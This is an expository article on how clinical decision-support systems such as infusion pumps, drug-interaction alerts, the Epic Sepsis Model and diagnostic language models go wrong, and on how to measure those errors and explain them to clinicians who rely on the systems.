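# Explaining error behaviour to operators of clinical decision-support systems

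## Kinds of error and how clinicians respond to them

A clinical decision-support system is software, or a device containing software, that gives a clinician a warning, score, finding or recommendation about a patient. Its operators are the people who use its output in care, mostly physicians and nurses but also pharmacists, radiographers and technicians. Every such system is sometimes wrong, so someone from the manufacturer, the hospital's IT department or a training team has to explain to the operators how it goes wrong.

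One very common kind of decision-support system is the drug-interaction alert, which warns a physician who orders two drugs that are dangerous together. Treatment machines and pumps also give warnings. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, should sound an alarm when the tubing clogs. The Therac-25, a notorious treatment machine, gave several patients massive radiation overdoses in the 1980s. A risk score reduces a patient's record to one number, such as the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image reader marks suspicious spots on a scan. The newest kind is the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, which can answer a clinician's question with a list of possible diagnoses in fluent prose.

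### Detected faults and silent errors

Infusion pumps provide simple examples of two kinds of error. The first is a detected fault, a failure that the system itself detects and can report. *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, a list from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, includes a patient who forgets to plug the pump back in after a walk. The battery runs low and the pump sounds an alarm, but the speaker volume is too low and nobody notices. The second kind is a silent error, a wrong output that the system presents as if it were right. The same list includes a pump that registers one key press as several, so that a user enters 10 mL per hour and the pump registers 100. No alarm sounds, because the software accepts 100 as a valid rate.

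When a system detects a fault, it can display an explanation immediately. The message needs to make clear what has failed, whether the treatment is still running and what to do next. A silent error triggers no message, so operators need to learn about such errors in advance, from a label or in training, or have some way of spotting doubtful output case by case.

Silent errors are a particular problem with systems that learn from data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a usually reliable model that receives an input unlike anything in its training data. The model may confidently predict a low risk of cancer instead of failing safely, and a busy clinician then stops considering alternatives. Language models can produce invented references and inaccurate summaries in the same assured prose as everything else. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and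 clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) thinks it plausible that this fluency makes clinicians more inclined to accept wrong output, but found no study that tested the idea directly.

Rule-based alerts also fail, often without anyone noticing. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* summarises a survey of chief medical informatics officers, most of whom reported at least one malfunction in their health system within the previous 12 months. In the cases that the investigators examined closely, the causes were software updates, changed data codes and rules that somebody had switched off by accident.

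### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a miss is the absence of a warning when something is. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) shows why an operator needs to know about each separately. Thirty US pharmacists checked pictures of filled medicine bottles with an AI aid that recommended accepting or rejecting each one. The researchers chose 100 bottles on which the aid performed as follows.

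| | Aid recommends rejecting | Aid recommends accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 24 wrongly filled bottles | 22 (hits) | 2 (misses) |
| 76 correctly filled bottles | 16 (false alarms) | 60 (correct acceptances) |

The aid was right on 82 bottles out of 100, but it was right much more often when it accepted a bottle than when it rejected one. Of the 38 rejections, 22 were right, so the positive predictive value (the share of a system's warnings that are right) was 58%. Of the 62 acceptances, 60 were right, which is 97%. A pharmacist who knew only the overall figure would trust the rejections too much and the acceptances too little, and would not know that the two wrong acceptances are the errors that could lead to a patient getting the wrong drug.

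The positive predictive value also depends on how common the problem is. If p is the share of bottles with the wrong contents, s the share of those that the aid catches, and f the share of good bottles that it rejects, then

PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

Here s is 22/24 and f is 16/76. If the aid were used with the same s and f in a pharmacy where only one bottle in a hundred is wrong, its positive predictive value would drop to about 4%.

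Designers can usually trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the warning threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the usual choice in safety-related work a fail-safe approach, in which designers set the threshold very low so that the system misses few critical events, and accept that most alarms will be false. Operators then come to respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon. A single miss may still reduce trust more than a single false alarm. In Kim and colleagues' study, pharmacists' trust fell further after the aid accepted a wrong bottle than after it rejected a good one, but each pharmacist saw only two misses, and the difference was clear only among those who also saw a plot of the aid's uncertainty.

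To handle false alarms, operators need to know what share of warnings are right and how to check one quickly. To handle misses, they need to know which problems the system tends to overlook, and that a problem may be present even without a warning.

### Chance errors and systematic errors

Some errors follow a pattern that an operator could learn. At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, for example, the ordering software checks for interacting drugs in a fixed window of seven days before and after each new order. If a patient stops one anticoagulant (a drug against blood clots) on Monday and starts another on Wednesday, the software therefore issues a "very severe" alert, although the two drugs never overlap. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found that half of all very severe alerts were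 for one of the newer oral anticoagulants together with another anticoagulant. When pharmacists reviewed 8,159 cases where a prescriber had overridden such an alert, the patient was really on both drugs in 88 of them.

This error is systematic, and one sentence is enough to explain it: when a patient switches anticoagulants, the stop date of the old one needs checking. It would be better still for the hospital to give each interaction its own time window, as Van De Sijpe and colleagues recommend. A single cause can produce systematic errors of both kinds, false alarms and misses. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, including some of each. A common cause was that the lists behind the rules included routes, such as application to the skin, by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the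 body.

Clinicians can't predict a chance error from the features of a case. An image-reading system may catch one small tumour and miss another that looks much the same to a radiologist. The only useful things to offer clinicians are an error rate and a way of working that doesn't depend on guessing which cases the system got wrong. Whether an error seems random or systematic depends partly on who has looked. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, and can't judge from them how a system performs across a population. An error that seems like bad luck on the ward may turn out to be part of a pattern once somebody has collected a few hundred cases.

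### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Trust is an attitude. The definition that Kim and colleagues use, from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, comes down to an expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour: acting on the system's output. (Some human-factors researchers use the word more narrowly, for taking the absence of an alarm as a true sign that all is well, and call it compliance when people respond to an alarm that does sound.)

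A person's attitude to a system can easily differ from their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. Appropriate reliance is what matters for patients. It means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system will usually be right, but will be wrong whenever the system is. Raees and Papangelis don't count this as appropriate reliance, because the person isn't telling good advice from bad.

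Automation bias is relying too much on an automated system, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system gave no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student ordered drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated prescribing system, and each patient's list included one plainly dangerous drug.

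For three of the patients the system gave no alerts, and the students missed the dangerous drug 49.1% of the time. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. For three other patients the researchers made the system warn about a safe drug instead of the dangerous one. The students then missed the dangerous drug 77.8% of the time, more often than with no alerts, and left out the safe drug 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

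The students had a reliable drug reference on the same screens, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. The researchers had not told them which kinds of error the system looked for. Since every student got the same caution, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little, but a great deal of automation bias clearly remained.

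Errors of omission are also easy to overlook afterwards. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) proposes the name "AI omission trust" for treating a system's silence as positive reassurance. That this is a separate mechanism is still a hypothesis, but the paper also identifies a practical problem with records. If a clinician follows a wrong recommendation, the log contains it, but if a clinician misses a diagnosis after the system stayed silent, the incident report shows only a human oversight.

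Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which clinicians dismiss correct output. Its best-known cause is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing many that were not useful. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, overriding can become so automatic that clinicians overlook true alerts along with false ones.

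A high override rate doesn't by itself show under-reliance, because many overrides may be justified. Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that prescribers at Leuven overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts over two years. When the hospital's pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of these overrides, they saw reason to step in on 453 (3.2%). In the rest, they judged that the interaction was irrelevant or that the prescriber had a good reason. If most of a system's warnings are useless, relying on it appropriately means ignoring most of them. The under-reliance in this study was in the 453 cases, and the override rate doesn't show which cases those were.

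An explanation of a system's errors succeeds if operators make better decisions with it than without it, whether or not they trust the system more. A good explanation would probably have lowered trust among the students who obeyed a false alarm about a safe drug. It might raise trust among clinicians who have stopped relying on a system after a few visible mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports studies in which trust collapsed after errors even though the system was performing within its expected range. A rise in trust alone is not evidence of success. The plot of uncertainty that Kim and colleagues gave to half of their pharmacists raised trust by the end of the task, but their analysis left out accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the plot helped anyone catch a wrong bottle.

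### How far wrong advice can pull an expert

The best-known test of whether qualified specialists lean on a computer is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, May 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps to decide what happens to the patient next. Beside each image they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system and chosen its suggestions themselves.

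The system's suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the readers reason to trust it. Its suggestions were wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Readers | Mean experience with mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
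| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers were about equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. With wrong suggestions, even radiologists with more than ten years of mammography experience got fewer than half of the cases right. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it put the case in a more serious category than the correct one. Their opinion of the system may help explain this. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that they gave median ratings of nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two for their own skill.

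A drop this large needs careful interpretation. The radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so the study can't show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment establishes that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but not how large the effect is in a working clinic.

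*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI product with ten readers from the English breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with AI prompts. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 cases with false prompts, however, specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on one normal mammogram when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI, which had placed three false prompts on it.

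This evidence is limited because the study had only ten readers, tested one vendor's product, and always ran the AI round second. Still, medical students were misled by both false alarms and misses, and novice radiologists followed wrong upward suggestions. Compared with those findings, this result suggests that experience may protect clinicians better against a system's false alarms than against its misses, though the tasks differ too much to be sure. If so, explanations for experienced readers should focus mostly on the images that the system leaves unmarked.

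## Finding out when and why the system errs

Explaining a system's errors to its operators requires an error profile, a description of how often the system errs, on which cases and why. The vendor's figures are a starting point, but the same software can perform very differently in two hospitals, so much of the work of compiling a profile is local. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score built into the patient-record software of the US company Epic Systems.

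### Collecting the cases

Finding out when and why the system errs requires consecutive local cases, each with the system's output and the right answer. Staff complaints and incident reports cannot replace these cases, because they seldom reveal what the system missed.

If possible, the hospital should collect the cases before anyone acts on the output. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied version 2 of the Epic model at three hospitals near Boston while it ran in "silent" mode, computing scores that no clinician saw. They collected 31,951 hospital stays in eleven weeks. Once alerts go live, an alert may prompt a physician to order cultures and antibiotics. Because researchers usually define sepsis partly by those orders, the alert can help make the prediction appear correct. Wong, Currey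 and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge this problem in their own study of four US health systems, where a silent test wasn't feasible because the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for care. Sepsis rates stayed level after the new version arrived, which suggests that the distortion was small.

Someone also has to decide what counts as the right answer. A University of Michigan team got much worse results for the first version of the model than Epic had published. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and the researcher thought Epic's definition, based on billing codes alone, was too imprecise to matter to patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues used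 a clinical definition that a computer can apply to the records, which requires cultures and antibiotics ordered close together plus worsening organ function. This definition doesn't count patients whose sepsis was never treated, so it leaves out cases that both the system and the clinicians missed. To find those cases, physicians would have to read a sample of charts, including some for which the system gave no alert.

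Measuring a system's sensitivity for a rare condition requires many admissions. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, evaluators need 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1², or roughly 92, patients who have the condition. At the 3.3% sepsis rate in the Boston hospitals, finding that many takes about 2,800 admissions.

### Counting each kind of error

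Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the system gives a warning. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it gives none. Both describe how often the system is right when the diagnosis is already known. An operator looking at a warning doesn't yet know the diagnosis, and so needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are correct.

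*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model recalculated its score every 15 minutes, and the study counted a score of 6 or more as a warning. The model warned in 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Sensitivity was therefore 33%, specificity 83%, and positive predictive value 12%.

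For 1,000 admissions, with the sepsis rate rounded to 7%, the result looks like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No warning | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

(The true rate was 6.6%. Without rounding, there are still 181 warnings, of which 22 are right, and 44 missed cases.)

About one warning in eight was right. The second row of the table matters just as much to an operator. Of the 819 patients without a warning, 47 (5.7%) had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients, so the absence of a warning was almost no reassurance. Overall accuracy would hide both problems. The model classified 795 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but a device that never gave a warning would classify 930 correctly.

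These figures are for version 1 of the model, which many hospitals no longer use. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and by August 2025 it reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. More than 100 organisations were still on version 1. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that version 1 did even worse in two county emergency departments in 2023, with a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%.

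Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters, and version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold. They set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
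| Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 37 | 94% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% | 20.0% |

The differences between sites are large, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. A hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. Operators should expect about one warning in four to be right in Oregon, and about one in eight in Michigan.

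Even these figures make the model look better than it does to an operator, because they count each hospital stay once. Tuttle and colleagues counted alerts in two ways for the same patients. By hospital stay, there were 6 false alerts for every true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the past two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. Counted that way, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is closer to what a nurse sees as the alerts come in.

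Counting by stay also favours the model because, for patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues' first method used only the eight hours before onset and so ignored any earlier false alerts. The AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.86 when counted by stay and 0.62 when counted by prediction. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A vendor could truthfully quote only the higher figure, so an error profile should state which unit it counts.

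### Breaking the totals down

A total can hide groups of patients for whom the system works quite differently. Tuttle and colleagues' results by age, with a warning threshold of 25, are a good example:

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34–69 | 16,485 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
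| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |
| All | 31,951 | 1,049 | 62.0% | 87.6% | 14.5% |

Patients over 69 made up a quarter of the stays but, by these rates, about three fifths of the false alarms. In patients under 34, the model hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases. Average error rates would therefore mislead operators on a geriatric ward and on a maternity ward in opposite directions. The estimate of missed cases in young patients is rough because it rests on 54 cases, and a 95% confidence interval for the share detected runs from about 24% to 49%.

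Performance was similar for men and women and, according to Tuttle and colleagues, across racial groups. Wong, Currey and colleagues also found no age, sex, racial or ethnic group whose results differed much from those expected from its sepsis rate.

Results can be broken down by more than patient group. An image reader's results may differ by scanner or image quality, and a risk score's by which inputs were missing. Published studies may exclude such cases, so their exclusions are worth checking. Epic advises against using version 2 scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no complete blood count yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.699).

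The Boston study has a smaller version of the same problem. Tuttle and colleagues excluded 119 stays in which the model's first score came only at the onset of sepsis. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity from 62% to about 56%. There are good reasons to exclude these patients when judging a model's predictions, but ward staff still have to care for them.

### Looking for causes

Error rates by group can help locate the causes of errors. The next step is to read the charts of missed patients and false alarms, look for something they share, and check whether it is rarer among the cases the system got right.

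Missing data is often the easiest cause of error to confirm. For example, operators can be told that a low score in the first hour means nothing if the blood count isn't back yet. One remedy may be to get blood results within the hour more consistently, which some of the hospitals could do better than others.

Errors on unfamiliar or unusually complex patients are harder to identify. Version 2 did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where 60% or more of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, than in Michigan and Oregon, where fewer than half did. Wong, Currey and colleagues infer that the model is probably better at detecting infections that patients have on arrival than those that develop in hospital. This fits earlier research, but the four sites differ in many ways, and the study didn't analyse the two kinds of sepsis separately. A hospital could analyse them separately in its own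 cases before telling ward nurses that the score works less well for their patients.

A third cause is a shortcut, a clue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is of little use in practice. Version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Patients who get antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but often they get them because a physician already suspects it. A model that relies on this clue can look accurate without giving the physician any new information. Ostermayer and colleagues found a median warning time of zero minutes in the two county emergency departments.

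A simple test for this kind of shortcut is to count only the scores from before clinicians first acted. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this by counting scores up to the first order for antibiotics, a body culture or lactate (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected), instead of up to the onset of sepsis. Version 2's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, and its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site. Version 1 did not maintain its performance as well.

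Software faults, such as a changed data code, usually start on a specific date, so a plot of warnings per day will often show a sudden, sustained rise or fall. Updates can introduce such faults, so it is worth repeating part of the analysis after each one.

The hospital's own settings can also cause errors. Many hospitals mute a sepsis alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC by prediction fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, mute the alerts that would have come at the right time. Wong, Currey and colleagues, who also simulated an eight-hour mute, recommend muting because it reduces the total number of alerts, though the remaining alerts were no more accurate. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore measure misses with the mute on,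 and operators should know that alerts may be muted when none appear.

### How language models err

A wrong risk score is either too high or too low, but the free text a language model writes can be wrong in more ways. An error profile for a language model has to count each type of error separately.

These systems can err by omission. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a test by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026. The models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but poorer at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. M3 Global Research adds that they tended to settle on one diagnosis too early, when several were still possible. The risk for an operator is that the list omits the right diagnosis and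 nothing in the answer indicates that it is missing.

*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, now an old model, beat physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. It adds that such models may be most useful early in care, when little information is available. This is compatible with the previous study's finding, because early diagnosis is hard for everyone, and a model can be at its weakest there and still do better than the physician.

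As well as omitting information, the model can generate a finding, a dose or a reference that doesn't exist, which is usually called hallucination. A reader can't spot this from the text alone, so whoever draws up the profile has to trace each statement in a sample of answers back to the patient's record or a published source. This is slow, but it also shows which kinds of statement operators most need to check.

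Answers can also vary between runs, because the software normally picks its words partly at random. If a model gets a certain case right in eight runs out of ten, a test that asks once will probably record a success, but one in five clinicians who ask the same question will get a wrong answer. The remedy is to run each test case several times and report how often the answer changes enough to alter treatment. Developers can also use this variation. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy partly by combining several responses, which helps only when the responses differ.

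Finally, a wrong answer may sound as sure as a right one. Reviewers can test this by marking how firmly the model words each answer before they learn whether it is correct. If the wrong answers come out just as firm, operators should hear plainly that the tone tells them nothing. (A numerical confidence score is a separate matter and needs its own test.)

Grading free text takes judgement, and Nori and colleagues offer a workable scale for diagnoses. A perfect answer gets five points, and one that names the main disease but misses a secondary detail or gets it slightly wrong gets four. An answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one gets three. Nori and colleagues counted four or more as correct because treatment would stay largely the same. A language model did the grading, and physicians checked 112 of its grades. They disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too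 strict. A hospital could copy the method cheaply, provided its own physicians also check a sample. But the scale covers only the final diagnosis, so a model could invent a test result while reaching it and still score five.

### Comparing the system with its operators

The profile also needs to include operators' own error rate on the same cases if it is to help them decide when to overrule the system. The 2021 Michigan study included such a comparison. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. It had warned in 6,971 stays, so clinicians would have had to respond to warnings in about 38 stays to find one patient whose treatment was late. Clinicians were already treating most of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified.

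The comparison can come out very differently with the newest diagnostic systems. MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how it decides what to ask about the patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the results come in. Microsoft's researchers published their evaluation in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

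Suppose a hospital introduced such a system and told physicians to override it whenever they disagreed. A physician who followed this instruction would always end up with their own diagnosis, so on the hard cases they would be right 36% of the time however good the system was. Accepting every answer from the system would give 47 more correct diagnoses in every 100 of these cases.

One can also ask who is likely to be right when the two disagree. If their errors were independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to fail on cases where the physician fails, 100 hard cases would divide like this:

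| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 30 | 53 |
| System wrong | 6 | 11 |

In the 59 cases where only the physician or only the system is right, the system is right in 53 (about 90%). For the emergency cases, the figure is about 80%. But a physician who disagrees with the system doesn't know that either of them is right. If the two also gave different answers in all 11 cases where both were wrong, the system would be right in 53 of 70 disagreements (76%).

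Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a baffling case tends to baffle everyone. But the conclusion survives without that assumption. Let c be the share of cases in which only the physician is right. The system's total is 47 points higher, so the share in which only the system is right must be c + 0.47. The system is then the right party in

(c + 0.47) / (2c + 0.47)

of the disagreements where one side is right. Since the system is wrong in only 17% of cases, c lies between 0 and 0.17, and the result lies between 79% and 100%. On these averages, no pattern of shared errors could make the physician the better bet. If hard cases are hard for both, the system's share rises above nine in ten, but so does the number of cases in which both are wrong, and a physician who takes agreement as confirmation won't catch those.

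It is less clear whether the 83% and 36% figures would hold in a hospital. To build the benchmark, Nori and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published cases into interactive puzzles, in which a physician or an AI system started with a few sentences and had to ask for everything else. A language model with the full case file answered the questions and made up plausible results for tests not in the original report. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But the physicians and AI systems being tested couldn't see the patient. Every case also had a published final diagnosis, so the benchmark can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone with nothing much wrong.

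The choice of physicians also matters. Park (2026), in the Korean article *Better Than a Doctor*, reports TechCrunch's objection that the study used internists and general practitioners, whereas real hospitals refer such cases to specialists or a team. A specialist's error rate could completely change the comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

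Operators normally see the system's answer and review it, rather than forming their own diagnosis first and then comparing the two. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor automation less carefully the more reliable it is, and that a plausible suggestion can stop them from considering less common alternatives. In the table above, the physician working alone would be right in 6 of the 17 cases that the system gets wrong. A physician who has already read the system's answer will probably correct fewer than 6, unless they know which kinds of case to doubt.

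## Choosing what to tell operators about errors

A full error profile includes error rates by age and threshold, suspected causes, and comparisons with the staff. That is more than anyone can keep in mind on a ward, so somebody has to cut it down to a few statements that change what operators do. Clinicians have told researchers fairly clearly what they want to know, but their wishes aren't a sufficient guide, because some true information about errors makes people rely on a system more than they should.

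### What clinicians ask for

In *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. As well as the reasons behind a single prediction, the pathologists wanted general facts about the system in advance: its known strengths and weaknesses, its medical point of view (for instance, whether it grades cancers severely or leniently), and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague grades severely can allow for it.

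Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024 for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians most wanted to judge whether their patient resembled those in the training data. One asked whether a system trained only on N1 patients, a category of cancer spread to the lymph nodes, would still be suitable for an N2 patient. They also preferred familiar terms, such as false positives and false negatives, to the AUC. One clinician could work out what the usual measures meant each time, but said, "I can't immediately say whether it's good or not".

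In a reanalysis of the same interviews, published in *JMIR Human Factors* in November 2026, Mingels found that clinicians emphasised how to use the output and act on it, while the AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance metrics. A developer who writes the explanation alone will therefore tend to give operators the error profile itself. Some of the experts recognised this problem, and one told Mingels that a developer without much clinical background can hardly judge which limitations are critical, so developers and clinicians need to choose them together.

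The sixteen participants were volunteers, and all the clinicians among them came from specialised hospitals, so they can't represent every operator. Mingels also thought that many of the clinicians knew too little about AI to describe their needs fully. For example, they asked for the number of patients in the training data as a guide to reliability, but a local error rate would be a better guide.

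*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the *Hello AI* team later wrote an introduction to the prostate system. The team started with the figures pathologists ask for, standard measures such as precision (also called positive predictive value) and recall (also called sensitivity). Pathologists couldn't tell from these how to work with the system, partly because they didn't know their own error rates on the same kinds of case.

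The developers then compared the system with general pathologists. It was particularly good at telling grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2, so it could stop pathologists from grading a mild cancer too high. Showing pathologists the numbers from this comparison still wasn't enough. Pathologists later said the most useful part of the introduction was a rule for when they can't decide between groups 1 and 2. If the system's grade is 1, they should consider it carefully, because they may be about to overgrade. The rule applies when pathologists hesitate, which they can easily notice while looking at a slide.

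Twenty pathologists received this introduction, plus a short summary each week for eight weeks, and graded biopsies with and without the system. Of the 17 who completed a survey afterwards, nine mentioned the rule.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the rule (9) | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention it (8) | 69% | 72% |

Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and don't conclude that the rule caused the difference. Conscientious people may both remember instructions and use a new tool well. But the two groups were about equally accurate without AI, so the nine weren't simply better pathologists. The table also shows that, even with weekly reminders, almost half of the group didn't bring up the single most useful sentence. An introduction with fifteen such sentences would probably do worse.

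### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term error boundary for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. If x is a case and h(x) is the system's output for it, the boundary is a function f(x, h(x)) that is true when the output is correct and false when it isn't. The error boundary of a sepsis score differs from its warning threshold, which separates patients who get an alert from those who don't, whether or not the score classifies them correctly.

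Operators have a rough idea of this boundary as part of their mental model, which is their working understanding of what the system does and when it fails. Where that idea is wrong, they accept bad advice or reject good advice.

Bansal and colleagues tested which boundaries people can learn. They paid online workers to play a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by using the result shown after each round to learn when Marvin failed.

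The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. When Marvin failed on a single kind of object, such as small circles, workers gradually learned to reject its advice there. One worker learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before she realised that colour didn't matter. Scores were lower when Marvin failed on two separate kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, and generally fell as the objects had more visible features.

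Inconsistent errors caused more trouble. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin failed on most small circles but never on anything else. When it failed on 85% of small circles and 15% of everything else, they hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a typical round.

The payments may explain part of this last result. Accepting Marvin's answer is worthwhile only if it is right more than 80% of the time, since 4p = 16(1 − p) at p = 0.8. Outside the small circles it was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when all errors were inside the boundary. Even a worker who knew the boundary perfectly would have gained little from it. The unequal payments are realistic, because in medicine accepting a wrong answer can also do far more harm than accepting a right one does good.

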